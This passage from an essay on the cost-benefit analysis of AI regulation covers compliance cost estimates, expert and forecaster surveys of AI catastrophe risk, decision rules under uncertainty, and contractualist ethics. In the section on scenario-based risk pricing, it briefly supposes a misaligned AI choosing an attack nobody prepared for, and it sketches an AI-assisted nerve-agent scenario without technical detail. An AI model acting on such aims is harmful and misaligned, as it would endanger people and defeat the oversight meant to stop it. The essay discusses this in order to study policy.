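AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025) quotes the breakdown from the state's assessment, which totals about $3.4 billion for the first year.

| Part of the proposal | First-year cost | Later cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Updates to existing privacy rules | $369 million | No estimate |
| Cybersecurity audits | $2.0 billion | $308–615 million |
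| Risk assessments | $207 million | $31–62 million |
| Automated decisions | $835 million | $125–250 million |

The $835 million figure comes from rough guesses. The economists assumed that programmers would need 240 to 360 hours per business at $91.14 an hour, or about $27,300 on average. They didn't know how many businesses the rules on automated decisions would affect, so they considered 25%, 50% and 100% of those covered by the privacy law. The average of the three is about 30,500 businesses, and multiplying this by the average cost gives $835 million. The total would be $358 million if a quarter of the businesses were affected and $1.43 billion if all of them were.

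AEI objects to the averaging and prefers to assume that every covered business will have to comply. This assumption gives a useful upper limit but is probably too high as a best guess, since some businesses don't use software to make significant decisions. AEI also asked three chatbots how long compliance would take. Claude and Grok gave first-year figures between 450 and 730 hours, while ChatGPT's were between 80 and 300. Those answers are a reason to check the official estimate, but a survey of businesses would be much better evidence.

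AEI's ten-year cost figure for automated decisions, $18–28 billion, appears to be about ten times too high. The first year costs $835 million and each of the next nine costs $125–250 million, so the total is $2.0–3.1 billion before discounting.

CalChamber (2025), a business group, said that the state agency had drastically underestimated the costs. The agency narrowed the rules in May 2025, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025) reports that this cut the estimated ten-year cost from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion.

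The benefits are much harder to assess. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* estimates that the final rules will cost $4.8 billion over ten years and bring $282 billion in benefits, so they would break even if they achieved only 1.7% of the expected benefits. But the forecast assumes that annual benefits will grow from $1.0 billion in 2028 to $111 billion in 2037, an average of 69% a year. Discounting the last year's benefits back to 2028 at 7% would still leave about $60 billion, so the discount rate matters less than whether the rules could prevent enough crime to produce benefits of that size.

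The agency put a money value on only one benefit, a lower risk of cybercrime. That benefit is a good reason to require cybersecurity audits, but it has little bearing on the rules on automated decisions. The agency also expects less discrimination and more control over personal information, but it put no value on either. Judging the rules on automated decisions therefore requires looking beyond the $282 billion.

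A break-even calculation can help here too. California has about 39 million residents, so the original $835 million comes to about $21 per resident in the first year, followed by $3–6 a year. People can reasonably disagree about whether the right to refuse an automated decision is worth that much. Some would say nobody should have to pay for such a right, but they may still want to know its cost.

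The comparison of alternatives is less helpful, because its figures are a poor guide to which version of the rules is best. In the 2024 assessment, the looser alternative cost 31% less than the proposed rules and the stricter one cost 83% more, as one would expect. In the final statement, however, the looser alternative costs $7.8 billion, compared with $4.8 billion for the rules themselves, and the stricter one brings $186 billion in benefits, compared with $282 billion for the rules. Perhaps the agency narrowed the rules without updating the alternatives to match.

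Nobody can yet compare the forecast cost of California's requirements for automated decisions with what businesses actually spend, because the requirements don't begin until 1 January 2027 (California Privacy Protection Agency, *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy*, 2025).

### A US reporting rule and the EU AI Act

The US Bureau of Industry and Security made a much smaller estimate for a reporting rule it proposed for frontier developers under President Biden. Companies with very advanced models or very large computing clusters would have had to send quarterly reports and answer follow-up questions within 30 days. The bureau expected the rule to apply to between zero and 15 companies and to take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours each for 15 companies.

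AEI reports that industry groups thought this estimate was far too low. An executive at a cryptocurrency payments company told a trade publication that compliance could cost a company up to $815,500 a year. Even at that rate, 15 companies would spend about $122 million over ten years. At the value used for the testing rule, the reporting rule would break even if it cut the risk of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 5 million. The dispute over hours therefore matters much less than what officials would do with the reports, because even 5,000 hours would be wasted if nobody acted on them.

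The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the EU AI Act compared several kinds of law, from a voluntary label to compulsory requirements for all AI systems. The Commission chose compulsory requirements for high-risk uses, with voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. It estimated that compliance would cost €6,000–7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that checking compliance could cost another €3,000–7,500. Together, these costs are roughly 5–9% of the system's value. Organisations that use these systems might also spend €5,000–8,000 a year on human oversight.

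These figures are useful to a company that sells hiring software, but they don't help much with catastrophic risk. EU legislators added the act's requirements for general-purpose models, including the most powerful ones, after the Commission made its proposal, so the 2021 estimates don't cover the part of the law closest to the testing rule in this example.

### Could cost-benefit review stop an AI rule?

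OIRA rarely rejects a rule outright. Susan Dudley, who once ran the office, reported in 2022 that agencies withdrew about 6% of the rules they sent for review and that OIRA returned fewer than 1%. Review can still weaken a rule, especially if it is narrow and technical and the agency has produced a detailed analysis. Many analyses are too superficial to show what should change. If the president opposes a rule on frontier AI or badly wants it, its adoption probably won't depend on whether the analysis is mediocre or excellent.

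Opponents challenge most large rules in court and win about 30% of the time. Most challenges concern matters other than the agency's analysis, such as procedure. Judges can strike down a rule if the analysis is arbitrary, but they usually ask only whether the agency gave a reason for its choices. An agency that explains why it chose a particular discount rate should be fairly safe on that point, although some judges may be stricter.

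A bigger legal risk is that a court decides Congress never gave the agency power to make the rule. Since 2024, courts no longer have to defer to agencies' interpretations of the law, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center says the government appears to be winning significantly fewer such disputes. A clear AI law from Congress would therefore probably protect a testing rule better than a more sophisticated estimate of the rule's benefits.

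### Decisions not to regulate

All of this applies only once an agency has proposed a rule. Livermore (2022) argues in *Catastrophic Risk Review* that this is the main reason cost-benefit analysis has done so little about catastrophes. An agency that proposes the testing rule has to show that it is worth $2 billion, but if no agency proposes it, nobody has to show that saving the $2 billion is worth the extra risk.

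This matters because, in Livermore's view, agencies don't always try to regulate as much as possible. If they did, they would propose every worthwhile rule along with many bad ones, and OIRA would only need to remove the bad ones. But they have limited staff and money, and they choose their work partly to satisfy courts, Congress, the White House and interest groups. A judge may reject a badly reasoned rule, but will hardly ever tell an agency that it should have worked on a more valuable one.

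The gap is smaller for familiar dangers such as car crashes, because established agencies already have the staff and legal powers to deal with them. For AI, there may be no agency with a clear duty to act. Livermore includes advanced AI among the risks the government could reduce with measures that would pass a cost-benefit test even under existing methods. An analyst would still have to test this claim for each measure, though the essay's general argument doesn't depend on it.

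Livermore proposes that OIRA lead a regular review to identify catastrophic risks and worthwhile ways to reduce them. Other agencies would take part, and the public would have at least one chance to comment. The review could recommend new rules, research funding or legislation. It would start with the backlog of neglected risks and then update its findings.

This has precedents. Under George W. Bush, OIRA sent "prompt letters" urging agencies to consider particular actions, including both new regulation and deregulation. Under Barack Obama, it asked agencies to look for old rules that needed revision, and many found large savings. Livermore warns that OIRA is already overworked and would need more money to do the same for catastrophes.

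The review would still require estimates of how much each measure reduces risk. But OIRA could start by calculating break-even points, which takes less information, and spend its research money on the measures that could plausibly reach them. It would also have to publish its reasons for leaving a risk alone, or the decision not to act would remain as hard to challenge as it is now. The bigger obstacle is political. OIRA's current priority is to help agencies repeal rules quickly, and an administration with that aim is unlikely to ask it to look for missing rules.

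## Testing whether uncertain estimates can support a decision

The calculation for the testing rule used an invented 0.1% chance that AI causes a global catastrophe this decade, but a real agency would need a source for that number. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts to find out why estimates of the danger run from near zero to 99%. An agency could justify almost any rule by picking from a range that wide, so it has to ask where the estimates come from and whether its decision depends on them.

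### Where the probabilities come from

Some estimates come from arguments. Toby Ord's 10% estimate for AI, which Shulman and Thornley used, is one researcher's considered judgement. Other people split a catastrophe into steps and multiply the probabilities. This shows readers what they might dispute, but small disagreements about each step compound. Five steps at 80% each give an overall probability of 33%, while five at 50% give 3%. Growiec and Prettner present several scenarios like this, and the one they link to the AI researcher Yann LeCun gives a probability below 0.01%. They also note that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have mentioned figures of about 10–25% in interviews, while their companies continue to develop the technology.

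Other estimates come from panels of forecasters. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the newest figures from a regularly surveyed panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years. The table shows the median expert's answers.

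| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

An agency would also need to know how likely each scenario is. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts gave a 60% chance that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. An agency that expects faster AI progress than this forecast implies should give the second row of the table more weight.

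Forecasters agree much more about smaller disasters than about extinction. The median expert estimated a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster estimated 70%. A rule to prevent harms of this size therefore has a firmer basis than one to prevent extinction.

Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts for benchmarks of AI research ability were mostly accurate. This result is encouraging, but predicting a test score a year ahead is very different from predicting whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity.

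In a 2022 tournament, the median expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion didn't materially change either side's views. The expert sample was skewed toward people with ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruist meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

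A smaller project in 2023 brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group estimated a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics estimated 0.12%.

Field explains such gaps by saying that many AI experts know little about the main ideas in AI safety, and that those who know least worry least. Perhaps the arguments persuade people who study them. But people who already worry are also more likely to study them, so the pattern doesn't establish which group is right.

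### How the wording changes the answer

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One random group gave a median probability of 5% that AI advances would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Another group gave a median of 10% that human inability to control AI would cause such an outcome. Losing control is only one way that AI advances could cause it, so the second probability can't really be higher than the first.

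In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's lead researcher, Katja Grace, agrees that experts' predictions are often inconsistent. She also says it isn't clear how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. An analyst who multiplies 5% by 8 billion deaths may therefore be counting deaths in futures where people survive but are disempowered.

Critics have suggested that worried researchers were more likely to take part. But the invitation didn't mention risk, and the median was also 5% among people who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. This is good evidence that activists didn't produce the result, though weaker evidence that 5% is accurate, since many who gave that estimate had barely considered the subject. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes one participant, Tim van Erven, who regretted taking part because the questions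 didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. Grace answers that even rough guesses disprove the common claim that nobody working in AI is worried.

A larger sample doesn't necessarily help. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?*, but AI Impacts notes that only 4% of those invited responded, compared with 15% in 2023. The results depend heavily on who responds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that attendees at a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean of 50.5% on a question adapted from the 2023 survey, compared with 16.2% among the researchers. The attendees had chosen to be there, but they also saw slightly different wording, picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and answered more than two years later.

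Asking for odds had the largest effect. In a survey that accompanied the 2022 tournament, college graduates put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 2%. People from the same sample who were shown examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked to fill in "1 in X" gave a median answer of 1 in 30 million. With 8 billion people alive, a 2% chance implies 160 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 30 million chance implies about 267.

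The percentage scale may have raised the first answer, and the examples may have lowered the second. AI Impacts doubts that experts who say 5% mean a tiny fraction of a percent, because they would round such a number to 0% or 1%. It also knows of only one study that found this effect. Still, an agency that commissions a survey should ask the question both ways before relying on the answer.

### Why the highest estimate is probably too high

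Even unbiased estimates can mislead someone who picks the option with the highest estimate. Suppose a foundation compares ten projects, each of which would prevent 100 deaths per $1 million. Its estimates are right on average, but each has a random error with a standard deviation of 50. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 177. If the foundation spends $1 million on that project, it will typically expect to prevent about 177 deaths but prevent only 100. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. It also affects the choice of cause. A donor who compares twenty possible disasters and picks the one with the highest estimated risk has probably overestimated that risk.

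The usual correction moves each estimate towards a prior, which is what the foundation would have expected before it studied the project:

corrected estimate = prior + w × (estimate − prior)

Here w = s² / (s² + e²), where s is the standard deviation of the projects' true effects and e is the standard deviation of the error. Suppose the prior is 100 deaths prevented and the foundation is choosing between two projects.

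| | Established method | Speculative idea |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated deaths prevented | 160 | 250 |
| Typical error | 20 | 100 |
| Corrected estimate if s = 30 | 142 | 112 |
| Corrected estimate if s = 100 | 158 | 175 |

If projects differ little, the speculative idea's high estimate is mostly luck, and the foundation should choose the established method. If s is above about 77, the speculative idea is the better choice. A malaria charity could estimate s from past programmes. AI safety funders have no such record, so two of them could apply the same correction with different values of s and fund different projects.

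When every estimate is equally unreliable, the correction leaves the ranking alone. It can still show that the best project isn't worth its cost.

### What is one safer century worth?

A model's structure can matter more than any of its inputs. In the earlier example based on Bostrom's work, a civilisation that survives lasts a billion years, so lowering the risk of extinction from 2% to 1% adds an expected ten million years. The philosopher David Thorstad considers what happens if the danger never goes away.

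Let v be the value of one century and r the chance of extinction in every century. The probability that humanity survives this century is 1 − r, the probability that it survives the next one too is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v(1 − r) / r

If people survive this century, they have its value, v, and can expect another v(1 − r)/r, which adds up to v/r. Now suppose safety work removes a fraction f of this century's risk. The chance of survival rises by f × r, so the gain is

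f × r × v/r = f × v

Removing half of this century's risk is worth half a century, and removing all of it is worth only one century, whether the risk was 20% or 0.2%. When the risk is higher, safety work is more likely to save humanity, but humanity is also likely to die out sooner afterwards. In the example above, reducing the risk from 2% to 1% is worth 50 years instead of ten million.

The usual reply is that we live in a "time of perils". On this view, humanity may be in unusual danger until it learns to handle its new technologies, perhaps with the help of safe AI, and the risk will then fall. If the risk drops to q per century after this one, survivors can expect a future worth v/q, and the gain from safety work becomes f × r × v/q. The table assumes that this century's risk, r, is 20% and that safety work removes a tenth of it (f = 0.1).

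| How long the 20% risk lasts | Risk per century afterwards | Gain in centuries |
|---|---|---|
| Forever | – | 0.1 |
| One century | 1% | 2 |
| One century | 0.01% | 200 |
| Ten centuries | 0.01% | 27 |
| Thirty centuries | 0.01% | 0.4 |

The reply works only if the period of high risk ends fairly soon and the risk is very small afterwards. That could happen, but an argument for astronomical stakes needs evidence for it. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) looks for evidence of a time of perils in the 2022 tournament's forecasts of biological catastrophe. It treats these forecasts as the best available but warns that they aren't necessarily correct. Forecasts up to 2100 also can't establish that the risk will stay low for thousands of years.

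Thorstad's result doesn't affect an analyst who counts only people alive today, because preventing their deaths is worth the same no matter how long humanity lasts afterwards.

### When nobody knows whether a project helps

The philosopher Hilary Greaves examines a different problem, which she calls cluelessness. Someone who holds a door open may delay a stranger by a second and so change who that stranger meets, who has children and which people exist in 500 years. There is no reason to expect these effects to be bad rather than good, so it seems fine to ignore them. Greaves is more worried about choices where there are specific reasons to expect both large benefits and large harms, and no good way to weigh them against each other.

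AI safety research may be one of these. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could prevent a disaster. It could also make the model easier to sell and so help to pay for a more dangerous one. In the earlier example of a grant that brings superintelligence forward by a week, the earlier launch caused about 2 million more deaths than it prevented. Suppose a grant prevents a million expected deaths through better methods and has a probability p of bringing the launch forward by a week. Its net effect is then

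1 million − (p × 2 million) deaths prevented

The grant prevents 200,000 deaths if p is 40% and causes 200,000 if p is 60%. It is hard to imagine evidence that would let a grantmaker choose confidently between those two values of p. Other effects could again change whether the grant does more good than harm, for example if it helped a careful company overtake a reckless one.

Leaving out the disputed effect amounts to assuming that p is zero, so it doesn't avoid the problem. Switching to another cause doesn't avoid it either. For example, saving children from malaria also affects population and economic growth for generations, and people disagree about whether some of those effects are good. A donor can look for projects that are less likely to speed up AI, such as protecting a company's models from theft, but even that could make the company more willing to build something dangerous.

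### Pricing disasters that haven't happened

The economist Frank Knight described a kind of uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but can't assign probabilities to them. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that frontier AI is even more uncertain, because nobody can list the events. It proposes that one group write detailed stories of possible catastrophes and another estimate how likely each one is and how large the losses would be.

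Carpenter and colleagues take as their model an American terrorism insurance programme, under which insurers estimate losses from attacks that have never happened. One scenario specifies the street corner in Atlanta where a car bomb containing radioactive caesium explodes, the size of the explosion and the wind direction. They sketch a similar scenario in which a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent and spreads it on the New York subway.

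An agency writes a scenario and sends it to underwriters, who price insurance. They estimate how often such an event would happen and what it would cost. The agency combines these figures with estimates for disasters that have already occurred, publishes the result and starts again with a new scenario.

Carpenter and colleagues compare this with an analyst who relies mainly on past events and thinks of each new scenario only with some probability π. If an event happens at a yearly rate λ and costs ξ on average, the analyst underestimates the expected yearly loss by

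(1 − π) × λ × ξ

If a scenario has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost $50 billion, an analyst with a 30% chance of thinking of it underestimates expected annual losses by $350 million on average. In the model, the analyst also underestimates how much losses could vary. Speculation helps most in the early rounds, while others are still slow to imagine the dangers. The agency should stop when another round would cost more than it is worth.

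Keeping the writers separate from the underwriters can also prevent panic. If the writers produce a terrifying story, underwriters who didn't write it are freer to call it extremely unlikely. Carpenter and colleagues warn regulators not to adopt the strictest possible rule just because an exercise includes a scenario in which the world ends.

These results come from a mathematical model, with no data from actual rounds of speculation. The main result depends on underwriters' estimates being right on average. If underwriters consistently overestimated the probability of frightening events tenfold, adding more scenarios could make the total less accurate. Carpenter and colleagues consider anxious underwriters and find that false alarms are more likely in the early rounds. They also admit that real disasters can trigger one another, that terrorists could learn from published scenarios, and that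 a misaligned AI might choose a form of attack that nobody had prepared for.

The method looks most useful for limited disasters such as the subway attack, because underwriters know something about hospitals, trains and lost business but have no comparable experience of human extinction. Even when their probability estimates are poor, a detailed scenario can show where someone could have stopped the attack, for example when the terrorist asked the AI for a recipe or tried to get into a laboratory.

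### Finding out whether the disagreement matters

An analyst can sometimes make a decision without settling which estimate is right. In a sensitivity analysis, she varies the uncertain inputs and checks whether the decision changes. Suppose the US government is considering a $10 billion AI safety programme. The table shows the programme's undiscounted benefit to Americans, assuming that an existential catastrophe would kill everyone and valuing each life at $10 million.

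| Chance of catastrophe | Programme removes 1% of the risk | Programme removes 0.01% of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (worried group) | $6.6 trillion | $66 billion |
| 0.12% (sceptics) | $40 billion | $0.4 billion |
| 1 in 30 million (graduates, asked for odds) | $1.1 million | $11,000 |

If the programme removes 1% of the risk, both the worried group and the sceptics should support it, even though their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of more than 160. If it removes only 0.01%, the worried group should still support it, but the sceptics should not. The government would then learn more by studying how much the programme reduces the risk than by running another survey about extinction.

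Sensitivity analysis can't determine which decision is better when reasonable inputs lead to opposite decisions. Its results also depend on the ranges the analyst tries, which were largely guesswork in Jones's simulations. Changing one input at a time can miss a problem that appears only when two inputs are wrong together.

### Choosing without a single probability

Another approach is to look for an option that does reasonably well whichever view is right. The invented figures below show deaths, in millions, under three policies for a powerful new AI system.

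| | If the system is dangerous | If the system is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Release it now | 800 | 0 |
| Test it first | 300 | 5 |
| Delay it for decades | 100 | 60 |

Testing first causes the fewest expected deaths whenever the chance of danger is between about 1% and 22%, although it would never be the best policy for someone who knew whether the system was dangerous. People who accept the expert panel's 2% estimate and people who accept its 10% estimate can therefore agree to test first. This approach fails if no such compromise exists, or if everyone has left out an important possibility. For example, if a rival would release a similar system untested, testing this one might prevent far fewer deaths than the table implies.

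Maximin is the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. Here it favours decades of delay, because the worst result of that option is 100 million deaths, compared with 300 million or 800 million for the others. The rule doesn't use probabilities, so it would favour the same delay even if the chance of danger were one in a million. In that case, the delay would almost certainly result in 60 million deaths for very little benefit.

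The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks maximin is usually a bad rule for regulators, but defends it in some circumstances. The case for it is strongest when officials can't assign probabilities, the worst outcome is catastrophic, and avoiding it doesn't cost too much or give up very large benefits. A $2 billion testing rule might meet these conditions, but a long ban on advanced AI probably wouldn't, because it could give up enormous gains in medicine and income. Officials may also know more than these conditions assume. If they are confident that the risk is between 0.1% and 20%, using maximin would mean ignoring that range.

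Maximin gives little help when both action and delay could be catastrophic. Suppose releasing the system could kill everyone, but delay could leave humanity unable to stop an engineered pandemic that kills everyone. The worst cases are equally bad, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either option, even if one catastrophe is a thousand times more likely than the other. The precautionary principle, under which governments should act against serious dangers without waiting for proof, has the same problem because it could justify either banning the system or hurrying to build it.

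Even without such a pandemic, delay can kill many people. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* says the median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if AI progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow. When both delaying and proceeding could lead to deaths, officials have to judge, at least roughly, which deaths are more likely, and that judgement is harder to criticise if they refuse to state a probability.

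Officials can also gather better information before they decide. In the table above, if the chance of danger is 10%, testing first leads to 34.5 million expected deaths. If officials could find out for certain whether the system was dangerous, they would delay a dangerous system and release a safe one, and expected deaths would fall to 10 million. Perfect information would therefore save 24.5 million lives in expectation, minus any lost while officials waited for it.

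Real information is usually much less helpful. The 2023 collaboration looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change participants' minds. The answer to one of the best questions would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the roughly 20-point gap between the two groups. In the example, someone whose estimate moved from 20% to 19% would still want to test first, so the answer would not help with this decision. A test that could move the estimate from 10% to 40% would be far more useful, if officials could still stop the release after seeing the result.

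## Setting limits that expected benefits cannot override

Suppose officials test a new AI system and estimate a 1% chance that it will kill everyone. In Bostrom's simplest model, releasing it would be far better than never releasing it, because a 99% chance of living for centuries outweighs the danger. Many people would still object by appealing to a side constraint, a rule that no company may take that chance with other people's lives, however large the expected benefits.

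### May a company put everyone at risk?

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who reaches a canal bridge just as it begins to lift. Jumping the gap would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing all four people in the car. The driver asks the passengers, and they say no. Häggström compares this with OpenAI's then-pending decision on whether to release GPT-5. AI offers a far larger benefit than saving five minutes, but it might kill eight billion people, nobody knows the probability, and OpenAI didn't ask those people whether they accepted the risk.

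A ban on exposing anyone to a risk of death without their consent would be the simplest explanation of what is wrong here, but it would also rule out driving. Decker uses this point in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* against people who oppose building human-level AI on grounds of duty. Someone who drives to work may run a person over, and someone who stops to chat may pass on a fatal flu, so showing that an act endangers others isn't enough to show that the act is wrong. Philosophers have debated this problem since at least 1974, when Robert Nozick discussed it, and Steigleder tries to solve it in *Risk and Rights*.

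A common defence of driving is that most people both impose its risks and benefit from it. A book review on the legal site Jotwell argues that if people impose risks on each other and many share the benefits, condemning those risks may be too strict. It grants that pedestrians who never drive have a stronger complaint.

Most of humanity is in the pedestrian's position with AI. A farmer in Malawi can't endanger OpenAI's shareholders in return, and may benefit much less from the product than they do. The size of the risk matters too. An American has about a 0.1% chance of dying in a car accident over ten years, so a 1% risk of death from a single AI release equals about a century of that risk. When a driver kills someone, an insurer can pay the family, but human extinction would leave no one to compensate.

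None of this rules out a small enough risk. Häggström wouldn't object to a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of extinction, which is far below the danger of crossing a street. At one in a million, the expected toll is 8,000 deaths. He takes that figure seriously but won't call the release forbidden on that basis alone, because multiplying tiny probabilities by huge harms leads to the paradoxes of fanaticism. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from AI development, partly because AI might save us from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying a figure like that to each new model, because after 35 releases at 2% each, humanity would more likely than not be extinct.

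Consent could make even a large risk acceptable, as it does in surgery. But if everyone has a veto over projects that affect the whole world, one person can stop any of them, and without vetoes some people will bear a risk they refused. Häggström therefore asks for collective instead of individual consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand. This is much better than a decision by one company's executives, though an American election wouldn't provide the consent of the 96% of people who live elsewhere.

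### Justifying a policy to each person

Contractualists hold that a policy must be justifiable to each person it affects. They compare people's complaints one at a time instead of adding them up. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, shows the appeal of this approach with the example of an unconscious man on a railway track. A bystander can save him by stopping the train, but this will make the passengers late. Most people think she must stop it however many passengers there are, even though enough small delays would add up to a greater total loss than one death.

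AI companies face similar choices. Suppose a chatbot has a safety check that interrupts conversations that seem to be about self-harm. The check often triggers by mistake, and removing it would save each of 500 million users ten minutes a year, or about 9,500 years in total. But removing it would also lead to one more death, of a young person who would otherwise have lived another 60 years. Even if a minute saved is worth only a hundredth of a minute of life, the users gain the equivalent of 95 years, so a utilitarian who accepts these figures would remove the check. A contractualist would keep the check, because they would compare the death with each user's ten minutes of annoyance.

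It matters who bears the risk, and here it falls mostly on people in crisis. If there are 10,000 of them, each faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of death in return for the same ten minutes. If the death could instead befall any of the 500 million users, each would be accepting a tiny risk for a small convenience, much as drivers do, and a contractualist might allow the change. Some safety rules already take account of who bears the risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter risk limits for people in places such as schools, hospitals and prisons.

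### Ten patients or a hundred million people

Curran applies the same reasoning to AI safety research, with awkward results. Arthur, a philanthropist, can pay to treat ten patients who will otherwise certainly die. He can instead fund research that halves a one-in-a-million risk of an AI catastrophe that would kill all 100 million people in a country. The last column below shows a variant in which each person faces the risk separately.

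| | Treat ten patients | AI research, everyone dies together | AI research, separate risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected lives saved | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Cut in each person's risk of death | Nearly 100% | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 2 million |
| Chance of saving anyone | Nearly certain | 1 in 2 million | Nearly certain |

An ex-ante contractualist looks at each person's prospects before anyone knows what will happen. Each patient would gain almost a whole life, while each of the 100 million would gain a 1 in 2 million chance of one, so on this view Arthur should treat the patients.

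Some philosophers allow lesser complaints to be added together only if they are serious enough compared with the greatest one. On this view, saving ten people from paralysis might outweigh saving one from death, but preventing any number of headaches could not. Curran doubts that tiny risks of death are serious enough to count. If Harry sees a child choking across a dangerous road, he ought to help, despite a very small chance that a car kills him. Curran argues that since Harry can't put his own tiny risk ahead of the child's life, the 100 million can't put theirs ahead of the patients' lives.

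An ex-post contractualist looks instead at the people who would end up harmed. If the risks were separate, about 100 people would die without the research and about 50 with it, and the complaints of the extra 50 would outweigh those of the ten patients. But when everyone lives or dies together, Arthur will almost certainly save nobody by funding the research. Curran discounts each of the 100 million complaints for the small chance that the research would save anyone, so the patients' complaints again prevail. Bostrom's critics wanted to count a shared catastrophe as worse than the same number of separate deaths, but on this view Arthur has less reason to spend money preventing it.

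One way to resist this is to decide which complaints are serious enough before discounting them for improbability. Curran responds with the example of a remote island with one inhabitant. A new flight path over the island would save many travellers time, but with a minuscule chance that a plane falls on the islander. If the islander's possible death is not discounted for its improbability and always outweighs convenience, the airline can never use the route, and the same objection would apply to almost every other activity.

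Curran doesn't conclude that we should ignore catastrophes. The same reasoning would count against much of what governments do about natural disasters, which is a reason to doubt contractualism. Perhaps no consistent theory can both require us to save the man on the track and allow us to spend money preventing catastrophes.

The result depends on one donation doing very little for each person. Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package would cut each American's risk of death by about 1 in 1,800, roughly a thousand times as much as Arthur's gift. Blocking a system with a 10% chance of killing everyone would cut the risk far more, and each person would have a serious complaint of their own if it were not blocked. So a contractualist may reject each of a thousand small AI safety grants and still support a law that achieves as much as all of them combined.

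### Supporting AI safety without adding up welfare

Curran's argument is also about whom to help. Arthur doesn't endanger the 100 million by treating the patients, whereas a company that releases a dangerous model endangers people. Many people who reject utilitarianism think the duty not to harm others is stricter than the duty to help them.

Human rights law offers another basis for limits. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) bases a government's obligation to regulate AI on the right to life, which several treaties protect and on which other human rights depend. A government with this duty has to act whether or not anyone has estimated how many people might live in the future. The same law can also favour using AI, for example to control disease outbreaks, so the duty to protect life doesn't automatically support a ban.

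People who reason from rights or individual complaints can therefore agree with a utilitarian that AI safety matters but disagree about what to do.

| Choice | Utilitarian who counts future people | Someone who puts rights or individual complaints first |
|---|---|---|
| Arthur's donation | Fund the AI research | Treat the ten patients |
| Release a system with a 1% chance of killing everyone | Wait, if waiting would lower the risk | Forbid it unless people consent |
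| Remove the chatbot's safety check | Remove it, if the time saved is worth enough | Keep it |
| Build a refuge from which survivors could repopulate the Earth | Possibly a high priority | Usually a low priority, since it saves few people |

The gap is widest for charities focused on the far future. Curran concludes in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* that contractualism is largely incompatible with longtermism. The title of Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* names a contractualist donor's alternative, the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bednets.

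### "If we do not build it, someone less careful will"

Developers who admit that AI could be catastrophic defend building it by arguing that staying out would make everyone less safe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, argues that if one company paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation hasn't arisen yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

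As a defence of building dangerous AI, the argument needs at least five premises:

1. Others will build it at about the same time whatever this company does.
2. They will be less careful.
3. The company's presence lowers the total risk, after allowing for any speed it adds to the race.
4. It has no better option, such as working for regulation or an agreement between developers.
5. If all this is true, the company may build it.

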